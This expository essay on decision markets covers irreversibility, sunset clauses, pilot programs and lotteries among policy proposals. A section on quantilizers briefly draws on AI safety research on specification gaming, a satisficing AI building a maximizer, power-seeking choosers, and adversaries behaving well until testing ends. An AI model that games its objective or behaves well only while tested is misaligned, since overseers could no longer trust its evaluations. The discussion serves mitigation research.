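Often both choices are partly irreversible. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, notes that a climate policy can commit companies to equipment they can't resell, which is a reason to wait, while greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which is a reason to act early. In his simplest model, harm is proportional to the stock of pollution, and the policy ends all emissions at a cost nobody can recover. A standard cost-benefit analysis would adopt the policy once the harm per unit of pollution reached a certain level. With uncertainty, Pindyck multiplies that level by *γ*/(*γ* − 1), where *γ* is the positive root of:

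½*σ*²*γ*(*γ* − 1) + *αγ* − *r* = 0

Here *α* is the growth rate of the harm, *σ* its yearly volatility and *r* the discount rate. With no growth and a discount rate of 4%, a volatility of 10% raises the hurdle by 42%, and one of 20% doubles it.

Other assumptions favor acting early. Pindyck describes a model by Charles Kolstad in which pollution never disperses. In that model, faster learning is a reason to cut emissions more immediately if the cuts involve no unrecoverable cost, but its effect is ambiguous if they do. According to *Option values and the timing of climate policy*, permanent pollution gives early action an option value only if people might later want to remove more of it than they can. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) shows that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't settle whether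 faster learning favors early cuts.

Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012) argue in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* that even people who doubt that humans cause warming have a reason to cut emissions, because the change would help show whether they are right. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), the empirical work usually favors an early carbon tax over waiting. That conclusion depends on the size of the effects in one field, and waiting could easily be better for a policy with large setup costs and harm that soon fades.

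### What the prices already include

A decision market may not need a separate premium. In the two-period example, suppose the welfare asset pays out on both periods, and traders expect the country to reconsider the policy once its quality is clear. If adoption is permanent, the pass price is 4 points above welfare without the policy, and the fail price is 6 points above. The predicted gain is −2, so the market rejects the policy even with no margin. If repeal is free, the pass price rises to 8 points above and the policy passes.

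Adding a premium for the quasi-option value would count that value twice. At a 70% chance of success, permanent adoption is worth 8 points and waiting is worth 7, so the predicted gain is 1 and the country should adopt. A premium of 3 points, the quasi-option value in this case, would block the policy and lose the country that point. Fisher and Hanemann made the same argument about cost-benefit analysis in 1985. They treat quasi-option value as a correction, like a tax on development, that is needed only when the calculation leaves out later learning.

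The prices include this value only if the asset pays out on welfare beyond the first period and traders expect that a rejected policy can be reconsidered. If the asset pays out on first-period welfare alone, the predicted gain is 2, and a premium of 4 corrects the error exactly. A longer payout period would also correct it. If traders expect a rejection to be final, the fail price includes no value from waiting, and the policy passes with a predicted gain of 4. A premium would then do harm, because never adopting the policy is worth 0. The country would do better to schedule a second decision, which raises the value of rejecting the policy now from 0 to 6.

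The prospect of later adoption can also delay a good policy. In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson notes that if traders expect a proposal to pass soon even if it fails today, the gap between the two prices will be small, which may keep it from passing. If traders were sure a policy worth 0.2 points a month would pass next month, the gap this month would be only 0.2, and the policy would fail a margin of 0.5. Hanson suggests first proposing a commitment not to adopt the policy for a long time if it fails in the coming round.

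In the two-period example, that commitment would remove the option to wait, and permanent adoption would then pass. But the market would first have to approve the commitment itself. Traders who foresaw permanent adoption would price welfare 4 points above the baseline with the commitment and 6 points above without it, so the commitment would fail. If traders are well informed, Hanson's remedy should pass only where delay would lose more welfare than the information gained by waiting would add.

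Hanson's cleaner method, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, is to open a new market just before each possible decision date and price waiting as one of the options. He was responding to a problem caused by information that arrives after traders set prices but before the decision. In an experiment by Bolton Bailey, coin A had a 60% chance of heads, while coin B had a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organizer would reveal coin B's type before trading closed, then flip the coin with the higher price and cancel trades in the other. Traders bid coin B far above coin A because they expected to get their money back if it turned out to be the tails coin. A policy whose quality might become clear during trading could be overpriced for the same reason.

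### Losses that the measure leaves out

Neither price includes the value of avoiding a loss that the welfare measure omits. Suppose a country can sell a stretch of coast to a port company or lease it for a year. The port adds 1 point a year to measured welfare. There is a 20% chance that by the second year people will care so much about open coastline that the port does 8 points of unmeasured harm. If that happens, parliament will refuse to renew the lease, or to sell the coast if it hasn't already.

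| Choice now | Measured welfare over two years | True welfare over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Lease for one year | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Reject, then decide next year | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The sale is the worst choice, although the prices rank it best, with a predicted gain of 1.2 points over rejection. The lease looks worse than the sale because the country might end it, and the measure would then record the lost income from the port but not the harm avoided. An irreversibility premium on the sale is justified here and involves no double counting. It should equal the expected unmeasured harm that the country could no longer prevent, which is 1.6 points.

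*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) gives a related reason to conserve things, based on uncertainty about what people will want in future. The paper finds that, under certain conditions, allowing for this uncertainty has the same effect as applying a lower discount rate to future benefits.

Hanson's delayed veto could make prices reflect some of this value. If parliament would add the coast to the welfare measure within the year, the veto market would price the sale at 0.4 and rejection at 0.8, and block the sale if that counted as a clear loss. The premium is most useful for harm that would take longer to recognize, but its size is then mostly guesswork. The lease also helps only if someone adds the coast to the measure or steps in when the lease expires. Otherwise the market will renew it, and the country will be no better off than if it had sold.

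## Sunset clauses, pilot programs and how reversible policies really are

The coastal lease runs out by itself, but by then the port company may have built quays and hired a thousand people. To undo a policy, a government needs a legal right to end it and enough political support to do so, and ending it has to bring back what was there before. A policy can have any one of these without the other two:

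| Policy | Legally reversible | Politically reversible | Physically reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act that opens a marsh to housing | Yes, parliament can repeal it | No, the new residents would fight repeal | No, the marsh has gone |
| A 50-year mining contract that the public has come to hate | No, the contract binds later governments | Yes | No, the mine has removed the hilltop |
| A tax exemption for homeowners, written into the constitution | No | No, most voters own homes | Yes, taxing homes again would destroy nothing |

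Expiry dates and pilots can make a policy easier to end legally and politically, but they can't restore a marsh. It would therefore be a mistake to set a low margin for the marsh act just because parliament can repeal it.

### How a sunset clause reverses the default

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature passes it again. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in this default, which matters a great deal because legislation is so hard to pass.

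A decision market with a margin has the same kind of inertia. Let *g* be the predicted gain from keeping a policy and *m* the margin for any change:

permanent law: keep if *g* > −*m*

law with a sunset clause: keep if *g* > *m*

Suppose the margin is one point, and four years after the road charge began, traders think it does 0.60 points of harm. If the charge is permanent, it stays, because the predicted gain from repeal is smaller than the margin. If it has a sunset clause, it lapses, but it would also lapse if traders thought it did 0.60 points of good.

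The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit because Congress would have to keep debating the army, and the opposition could use each debate to warn the public. Gersen adds that lawmakers know more by the time a temporary law expires, and that if the law was passed after a disaster, the alarm may have faded. On this account, a sunset clause is most useful when the first decision is likely to be wrong, but it also forces lawmakers to bargain again over good laws and gives opponents an easy chance to end them.

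An expiry date also makes a law less valuable to the people who lobby for it. If a law is worth *v* a year to an industry, and each year's benefit counts for 5% less than the last, a permanent law is worth 20*v* and a five-year law about 4.5*v*. But if the industry expects a 90% chance of renewal every five years, the value is:

4.5*v* / (1 − 0.90 × 0.95⁵) ≈ 15*v*

Most of the effect therefore disappears if renewal is routine. Opponents may also resist temporary laws less, and Gersen mentions anecdotal evidence that such laws are harder to block. If lawmakers also study temporary laws less carefully, a sunset clause could let in policies that the country would otherwise have rejected.

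### What happened at the expiry dates

| US law | First expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tax cuts of 2001 | End of 2010 | Congress extended them for two years, then made most of them permanent in January 2013 |
| Dividend and capital-gains tax cuts of 2003 | End of 2008 | Congress extended them twice, then kept them for most taxpayers |
| Individual tax cuts of 2017 | End of 2025 | Congress made most of them permanent in July 2025 |
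| Patriot Act surveillance powers | End of 2005 | Congress renewed most of them in March 2006 |
| Ban on certain assault weapons | 2004 | The ban lapsed |
| Independent counsel law | 1983 | Congress renewed it several times, then let it lapse |

The tax cuts had expiry dates mainly because of a budget rule. A bill that avoids the Senate's usual 60-vote requirement must not add to deficits beyond the years its budget covers, so Congress set the cuts to expire in time to comply. *Lasting legislation* (Kysar, 2011) counts more than 100 temporary tax provisions, up from fewer than two dozen.

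Supporters of temporary tax laws expected them to promote fiscal responsibility, because Congress would face the full cost at each renewal. Kysar doubts this, and doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. In 2025 the Senate measured its tax bill against a baseline that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue, so extending them appeared to cost nothing. The cost was trillions of dollars on the usual baseline.

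Whether Congress renews a temporary law may have little to do with how well it worked. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether the lawmakers who can block a bill would accept the permanent policy that returns when the law expires. Suppose a temporary law cuts a tax rate from 40% to 35%. If all of these lawmakers want a rate below 40%, they will agree on a new one, though it needn't be 35%. If one of them is happy with 40%, the cut lapses.

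One major surveillance power did lapse recently. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) reports that Congress had set a new expiry date each time it renewed the section, and that the section was automatically repealed on June 12, 2026. Efforts to pass a temporary extension had failed "in bipartisan fashion", according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026).

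The collection continued anyway, because a court approves the program for up to a year at a time and the law lets each approval remain in force until it expires. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an estimate that the latest approval lasts until March 17, 2027. After that, agencies would generally need a court order for each target. This delay makes a lapse less dangerous, which matters because the program supplies more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to government figures in McDaniel (2026), *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The delay also gives Congress less reason to settle the dispute on time.

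Expiry dates did give critics a chance to change the program. Congress renewed it in 2024 and wrote into law the FBI's internal approval procedures for searching Americans' data. Such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024 and then rose to 7,413 in 2025, though we can't tell how much of the fall the law caused. But lawmakers can also choose a convenient moment to renew. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, describes privacy advocates' complaint that two senior Democrats wanted the outgoing Congress to renew the program before newly elected members arrived.

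Some expiry dates have almost no effect. Authorizations are laws that guide how much Congress spends on a program, and the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) lists 1,447 that had expired before fiscal 2026. Congress still provided $494 billion for activities tied to 512 of them. In a 2024 report, the office found that about half of the authorizations it identified had expired at least ten years earlier, the oldest in 1980. House and Senate rules can block such spending, but lawmakers often waive them.

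### The state sunset reviews

In the 1970s, American states began to put expiry dates on whole agencies. Thirty-six states eventually passed broad sunset laws, but only 22 still used them by 1992, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures reproduced by Encyclopedia.pub. Florida, one of the first, ended its sunset statute in 2011, according to Baugus and Bose (2015), *Sunset Legislation in the States*.

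*Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* concludes that legislatures rubber-stamped most extensions. Gersen adds that sunset reviews took a lot of officials' time for uncertain benefits, and quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's guess that the reviews abolished only trivial rules that lawmakers would have repealed anyway.

Texas has kept a stronger sunset law. A commission reviews each agency, usually every 12 years, and holds public hearings. If the legislature does nothing, the agency closes. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that the commission reviewed 13 state bodies in 2024–25 and that the legislature adopted a substantial share of its recommendations. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) notes that President Trump's 2025 order putting expiry dates on energy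 rules created no equivalent commission.

Even in Texas, the threat of closure isn't always credible. In 2019 the legislature failed to renew the state's plumbing board, and the governor kept it open using emergency powers from an earlier hurricane. Closing a badly run licensing agency overnight could easily be worse than keeping it, so a choice between renewal and abolition favors renewal.

The newest study, *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026), reviewed earlier work and found no evidence that sunset laws reduced waste, and no difference in spending between states with many sunset provisions and states with few. Its own main estimate is that the laws raised GDP per person by $14,000, or 59.8%. That is too large to believe for a law about agency reviews, and other differences between the states probably explain much of it. A second method, which compares each state with a weighted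 mix of others, gave a robust result only for Tennessee, where the gain was $3,000 per person.

In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarizes the research and concludes that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. This conclusion fits the history of the laws better than the GDP figure does.

### Why policies outlast their reasons

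Close referendums are a good test of policy persistence, because a policy that wins 50.5% of the vote probably has about as much support as one that wins 49.5%. Among US state referendums since 1900 with margins within 2.5 percentage points, just under 80% of the policies that passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that failed.

One explanation is that beneficiaries organize. Suppose a subsidy gives 1,000 firms $10,000 a year each and costs 10 million taxpayers $2 a year each. It loses $10 million a year overall, but each firm has good reason to pay a lobbyist to defend it, while each taxpayer has little reason to oppose it.

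Policies can also persist because people invest around them, as Coate and Morris (1995) argue in *Policy Persistence*. Suppose a government spends $10 million a year subsidizing rail freight while a road bridge is closed. The subsidy is worth $12 million a year to shippers during the closure and would normally be worth $8 million. But if the shippers build sidings next to the railway, the subsidy will still be worth $11 million a year to them after the bridge reopens. They will then fight to keep a subsidy that nobody would have introduced in normal times. Coate and Morris show that such persistence can leave everyone worse off than under another feasible sequence of policies. For example, lawmakers who foresee the fight may refuse to help shippers at all, even if everyone would prefer a subsidy that ended with the closure.

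Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik gave a third explanation in *Resistance to Reform* (1991). In their example, a reform gains 51 voters $5 each and costs 49 voters $1 each. If everyone knew who would gain, it would pass. But suppose 49 of the winners know that they will gain, while the other 51 voters know only that two of them will. The expected result for each of those 51 is:

(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 = −$0.76

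The reform fails by 51 votes to 49 because two of the people who would gain from it don't know that they would, and vote against it. If a government imposed it for a year, those two would find out, and a majority would vote to keep it.

The referendum results showed little sign that policies built up their own support over time. They better fit a simpler explanation, that people stop paying attention once the vote is over. Still, a referendum on an obscure state rule may not involve the large private investments that Coate and Morris had in mind.

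### Stockholm's seven-month trial

From January to July 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter or leave the inner city. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. The city then switched the charge off and held a referendum in September, in which about 53% of those who voted yes or no chose to bring it back. Only around a third of residents had supported it before the trial. The charge became permanent in August 2007, and support later rose to about 70%, according to the transport researcher Jonas Eliasson.

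The trial covered the whole inner city, so regular drivers could find out what the charge meant for them. A pilot in another city would have been less useful for this. In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, such a pilot would confirm that 51 people in every 100 gain, which the voters already knew, but the 51 who were unsure how they would fare still wouldn't know which two of them would gain.

Opinion can also change for reasons unrelated to a policy's merits. Gothenburg introduced a congestion charge in 2013 without a trial, and kept it even though 57% of voters opposed it in an advisory referendum the next year. As in Stockholm, support rose after the charge began. In *Why Experience Changes Attitudes to Congestion Pricing* (2016), Maria Börjesson, Eliasson and Carl Hamilton attributed the change mainly to a preference for whatever is already in place. This preference may also explain part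 of the change in Stockholm. A trial can therefore make a policy politically harder to reverse, even if the trial was meant to keep it reversible.

### What a pilot leaves out

A well-run pilot shows only what happened in the places that took part, under the people who ran it. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), Hunt Allcott studied how well such results predict effects elsewhere, using 111 randomized trials with 8.6 million American households. The trials tested a program that mailed people reports comparing their energy use with their neighbors'. Predictions from the first 10 sites overestimated the savings at the next 101 by roughly half a percentage point of energy use, a large error for a program that typically saves 1% to 2%.

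The early sites were unusual in ways that even detailed household data didn't correct for. Utilities in more environmentalist areas tended to join first, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also started with their heaviest users, who had the most to save. All ten successful replications came from favorable places, but that many successes would reassure most governments.

In *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya* (2018), Tessa Bold and colleagues tested whether a program's results depend on who runs it. Some of the 192 schools in their trial could hire an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations where the charity World Vision ran the program, but there was no effect where the Kenyan government ran it with identical contracts.

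Differences between the teachers explained little of this gap. Bold and colleagues point to delays and to political opposition as the government was hiring 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union fought the plan, and the government agreed to give those teachers permanent jobs. The threat of losing a contract was meant to be part of teachers' motivation to work harder, and it disappeared because the program had grown large enough to provoke union opposition.

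Pilots can also mislead because people know they are temporary. Few drivers will move house because of a seven-month road charge, so a trial may miss the long-run response. A temporary tax cut may have a larger effect than a permanent one would if people rush to report income before it ends. A small pilot also won't reveal effects that appear only at full scale, such as a shortage of qualified teachers.

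### Pilot prices, repeal markets and renewal tests

A decision market could price a pilot's results separately from those of national expansion. For the Kenyan program, one asset would pay out on test scores in the pilot schools. Another would pay out on national scores two years after the government took over, and its trades would be cancelled if the government never did. A trader who expected the union to win could sell the national asset while still predicting a successful pilot. In the energy program, a trader who noticed that only enthusiastic utilities had joined could do the same. Both failures depended on facts that informed people could have known, so a price on expansion might well have reflected them.

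If the country chose the pilot regions at random, traders could also price the average result in regions with the policy and in regions without it. Both prices could then be compared with actual results, whereas with ordinary pass and fail markets only one of the two outcomes ever occurs. This would help show whether traders consistently undervalue the status quo. A pilot in ten regions would need assets that pay out on something narrower than national welfare, such as test scores or traffic.

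A repeal market would open on the day a policy takes effect and compare welfare if the country keeps the policy with welfare if the country repeals it. This mainly addresses lost attention, because a trader who finds evidence of harm can act on it at once, while an unhappy citizen may have to wait 12 years for a hearing under a state sunset law. If the prices control the decision, organized beneficiaries can't keep the policy just by lobbying a committee.

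A repeal market would help less with investments that depend on the policy. Once the shippers have built their sidings, ending the rail subsidy would waste them, so the market could correctly favor keeping the subsidy, even though it should have ended when the bridge closure did. A firm expiry date, announced before anyone builds, would work better if people believed it.

Renewal could also require passing the original adoption test again. This would replace routine approval with a specific prediction about welfare, priced separately from any other bill. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes a related check without markets, in which government inspectors would review the costs and benefits of major rules after they take effect.

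The original margin may be too strict for repeated reviews, because a good policy has to pass each time. Suppose price noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and is independent across five reviews. The table compares a policy whose true effect is +1.5 points with one whose true effect is −0.5 points.

| Rule at each review | Good policy survives all five | Harmful policy survives all five |
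|---|---|---|
| Lapses unless keeping it gains more than 1 point | 42% | Almost never |
| Continues unless repeal gains more than 1 point | Almost always | 42% |
| Lapses unless keeping it has a positive predicted gain | 99% | 0.01% |

If no margin is required, the choice of default hardly matters as long as people trade. A country could therefore require a large gain to adopt a policy but any positive gain to renew it, and let the policy lapse if no market forms. None of these rules would catch harm that the welfare measure omits. Judging renewal by the latest definition of welfare would help if parliament had corrected the measure since adoption, and it would give people more time to notice the omission than Hanson's delayed veto does.

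Prices should also make it harder to hide costs behind an expiry date, as Congress did with the tax cuts. If the welfare asset pays out on conditions well after that date, traders will price a "temporary" tax cut by how likely it is to continue. But the country would have to decide in advance what replaces an expired policy. A market choosing between a poor plumbing board and no board at all would probably keep the board, so the fallback should be acceptable, such as the previous rules or a caretaker. Spending also has to stop when a policy fails its renewal test, or failing the test will have as little effect as the expiry of the US authorization in 1980.

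## Choosing by lottery among acceptable proposals

A policy that exploits a gap in the welfare measure can pass its renewal test as easily as its adoption test, because raising the measure helps it pass both. If the country always adopts the highest-priced proposal, a single effective exploit is enough for such a policy to be adopted. A lottery among the best proposals is unlikely to select an exploit, provided exploits are rare among them.

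### The quantilizer's guarantee

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked out the mathematics for AI systems in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution and draws one action from that fraction, in proportion to the trusted probabilities.

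Let *D*(*a*) be the trusted probability of action *a*. The actions that remain have a total probability of *q*, so dividing by *q* makes their chances add up to 1. For every action:

chance of choosing *a* ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

Now let *h*(*a*) be the harm from *a* that the score leaves out, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives:

expected harm from the draw ≤ expected harm under the trusted distribution / *q*

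The lottery limits risk if harmful proposals are rare in the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows which ones they are. Suppose 1 proposal in 10,000 is catastrophic and *q* is 5%. The risk per decision is then at most 1 in 500, even if every catastrophic proposal ranks near the top. Over 100 independent decisions, the risk is at most 1 − (1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰, or about 18%.

The table is based on the assumptions that measured gains in the trusted distribution average zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that a catastrophe causes a loss of 500 points.

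| *q* | Average measured gain | Highest risk per decision | Highest risk over 100 decisions | Guaranteed average true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | −0.05 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1 in 5,000 | 2% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1.25 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 1 in 500 | 18% | 1.06 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 100 | 63% | −2.33 |

The guarantee is best at a *q* of about 10%. Lowering *q* further adds more to the possible harm than to the measured gain. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's results, reports that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with the same limit on harm. A chooser that gives any proposal a higher chance than *D*(*a*)/*q* breaks the limit if all the harm is in that proposal.

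*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the harm also has to be one-sided. Suppose 1% of ordinary policies do 50 points of unmeasured good and another 1% do 50 points of unmeasured harm. These effects cancel out on average, but the top 5% of policies might include all of the harmful ones and none of the good ones, for an average loss of 10 points. If the measure can miss benefits of any size as well as harms, only copying the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

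Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recorded human play as the trusted distribution. In a pinball game, a program could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Programs that maximized the score exploited such flaws in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation in only one task and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only one where the theory offered a guarantee. Only 380 pinball games were recorded, so the top 1% would have been about four games.

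Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee if combinations of policies cause harm. With a *q* of 5%, each choice can be up to 20 times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so a harmful pair can be up to 400 times as likely and a harmful set of three up to 8,000 times. Losses like the countryside's in the earlier example could grow in this way even if each draw were safe on its own, because each policy makes later ones more harmful.

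### Satisficing and other mild methods

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for accepting a good enough option instead of searching for the best. A decision market that adopts any proposal above a margin is a satisficer. In the earlier example, where 1% of proposals were exploits, a margin of 1 let through 17% of all proposals. Of those, 6% were exploits, almost exactly the quantilizer's limit of 1% divided by 17%. Unlike a quantilizer, which fixes the fraction of proposals that qualify, a fixed margin may let through 17% one year and 0.6% the next.

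Satisficing also doesn't specify which acceptable option to choose. MIRI describes the objection that a satisficing AI system might build a maximizer, since a maximizer would easily meet the target. A country could do something similar by passing an act that hands transport policy to an agency with orders to raise measured welfare by any legal means. The act might clear every margin, but a quantilizer would rarely select it if ordinary lawmakers would rarely propose it.

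Developers of language models often use a method similar to the quantilizer called best-of-*N* sampling, in which a model writes several answers and a scorer picks the best. The country could likewise draw 20 proposals at random from the trusted distribution and adopt the one the market rates highest. A catastrophic proposal can win only if it is among the 20, so the risk is again at most 1 in 500. The average measured gain is 1.87 points, slightly less than the quantilizer's 2.06.

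Limits on KL divergence, the measure that developers use to keep a model near its original version, protect much less against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with a *q* of 5% has a KL divergence of 3.0. Another chooser with the same divergence could pick the 1-in-10,000 catastrophe 40% of the time. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan recommended penalizing chi-squared divergence instead, which rises faster when a rare action becomes common. Capping chi-squared divergence at the quantilizer's level would cut the 40% to about 4%, still well above the quantilizer's 0.2%.

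Forethought, a research organization, has proposed making AI systems risk-averse in a way compatible with maximizing expected utility. That should discourage a system from taking what it recognizes as gambles. It wouldn't help with the hospital reclassification discussed earlier, because the reclassification is almost certain to raise the measure.

Choosing at random gives no protection unless the distribution is a good one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes several kinds of choosers, including quantilizers with a uniform distribution over outcomes, and concludes that they tend to seek power for most of the goals they might have.

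### Finding a distribution to trust

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI, compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. It also raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. For a country, the closest counterpart is probably the set of proposals that ordinary lawmaking would produce. That could mean drafts from government departments, bills from elected members, or laws that similar countries already have.

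Such a distribution also limits the good the market can do, because a brilliant policy that no department would think of has almost no chance of winning. Finding such policies is part of futarchy's appeal.

It is also hard to show that catastrophes are as rare as the guarantee requires. If a country has passed 3,000 laws without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. With a *q* of 5%, a rate of 1 in 1,000 allows a risk of 1 in 50 per decision. Supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 laws, and many of the older ones would have been passed when the country was very different.

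A small pool causes a different problem, because the lottery may have only one proposal to draw from. The top 5% of the 22 projects in the Optimism contest is a single project, so a quantilizer would have picked the market's favorite. The guarantee would then depend entirely on how the 22 projects got onto the list.

### When proposers flood the pool

In an open decision market, proposers decide what is in the pool. Suppose 1,000 honest proposals compete for one place, and a company submits 53 versions of a harmful policy that all have very high predicted gains. The harmful versions make up just over 5% of the pool, so they fill the top 5%, and the company is certain to win the draw. In general, if harmful proposals are a fraction *f* of the pool:

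highest chance of a harmful choice = *f* / *q*, up to a maximum of 1

Once *f* reaches *q*, the guarantee offers no protection. A few years without harm wouldn't prove that the pool was safe. *Embedded Agency* notes that adversaries have a reason to behave well until testing is over.

| Remedy | Result of the attempt to flood | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | The company is certain to win | No protection |
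| $100,000 fee, refunded tenfold on approval | The company still wins, at a net cost of $4.3 million | Honest proposers rarely get the fee back |
| One proposal each from 1,000 randomly chosen adults | About a 2% chance if 1 adult in 1,000 backs the company | The company can bribe the people chosen |
| Weights fixed from past laws, with 2% for this field | At most a 40% chance | New kinds of policy get no weight |

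Fees work badly with a lottery. An honest proposal in the top 5% of 1,000 has a 1-in-50 chance of being drawn, so the tenfold refund on a $100,000 fee is worth only $20,000 on average. The country could raise the refund to fifty times the fee, but then the company would pay $5.3 million for its 53 entries and get $5 million back.

If proposers are sampled at random, the pool of proposals depends on the population rather than on money. But a company that needs 50 of the 1,000 people sampled to submit its proposal could pay each of them $10,000, or $500,000 in total, so the organizers would have to keep the names secret until the proposals were in. People chosen at random may also have little idea what to propose, although they could sponsor an expert's plan.

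Historical weights are the hardest to manipulate, because nobody can change which laws were passed in the past. If 2% of past laws concerned ports, all port proposals would share 2% of the probability, whether there were 3 of them or 300. The company could still crowd out every other port proposal by submitting many of its own. Smaller categories would reduce the company's chances further, but somebody would have to decide which category each proposal belonged to.

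### What research-funding lotteries show

The closest working examples are in research funding. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each, since 2013. A panel decides which proposals are viable and potentially transformative, and a random draw picks the winners from those. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when proposals near the funding line are too close in quality to rank, and the British Academy has used partial randomization for its small grants since 2022.

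The usual argument for such lotteries is that panels can't rank good proposals reliably. Nicholas Graves, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke studied 2,705 applications to Australia's main health research funder in a 2011 article in the *BMJ*. Given the variation between panel members' scores, 9% of the applications would always have won funding and 61% never would. The result depended on chance for the other 29%, which accounted for 59% of the grants the funder made.

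American evidence is mixed. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants from the National Institutes of Health and found that grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations. In 2016, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalyzed the grants with the best scores and found that differences among those scores predicted very little. Panels may therefore be much better at screening out weak proposals than at choosing among strong ones.

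The same reasoning applies to noisy prices. Suppose a market prices 20 proposals whose true gains average zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the price noise has the same standard deviation. The highest-priced proposal has an average true gain of 1.32 points, compared with 0.86 for a random draw from the top five. If the noise variance is nine times as large, the figures fall to 0.59 and 0.38. The lottery gives up about a third of the gain in both cases, but with the noisier prices the loss is 0.21 points instead of 0.46, which is easier to accept.

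We can't learn from funding lotteries whether the quantilizer's guarantee works in practice. A panel's mistake usually wastes a modest grant, and it would take thousands of draws to see whether a lottery prevents a 1-in-10,000 disaster.

### Randomizing to keep traders honest

Another argument for lotteries concerns the prices. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that always choosing the option with the best forecast can reward false reports. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable.

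The market's current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays experts for improving the forecast of whichever option it chooses. If she reports honestly, it chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved wind's forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she thinks is the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 for her correction under the example's scoring formula.

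Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting can be an expert's single best strategy only if every option has some chance of adoption, whatever the final forecasts are. If two experts disagree only about an option the company will never choose, they expect the same payment for any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both.

Giving every option a chance is enough if the company also divides each payment by the chance of the option it chose:

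payment = ordinary score / chance of choosing that option

Suppose the company chooses the better-looking option 95% of the time and the other 5%. If the expert is honest, there is now a 5% chance that the company chooses solar, but her payment is then 20 times as large, so she again expects 2/9. Lying about wind would reduce her expected payment by 0.32, because wind always has some chance of being tested. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one exam question. If any question might be graded, and the ones less likely to be graded count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

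*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run such a market with tradable assets instead of scores. Traders get the same expected payoffs, but the spread of actual payoffs may differ. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulates programs that each have part of the information. Under scoring that rewards honesty, they learned as efficiently as one program that had all of it. Deterministic rules, which don't reward honesty, produced more complicated behavior.

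A quantilizer doesn't meet the condition, because it gives the bottom 95% of options no chance of being chosen. But a country could quantilize 99% of the time and draw from the whole trusted pool the other 1%. Every proposal would then have some chance, and none would have more than *D*(*a*)/*q*, so the guarantee on harm would still hold.

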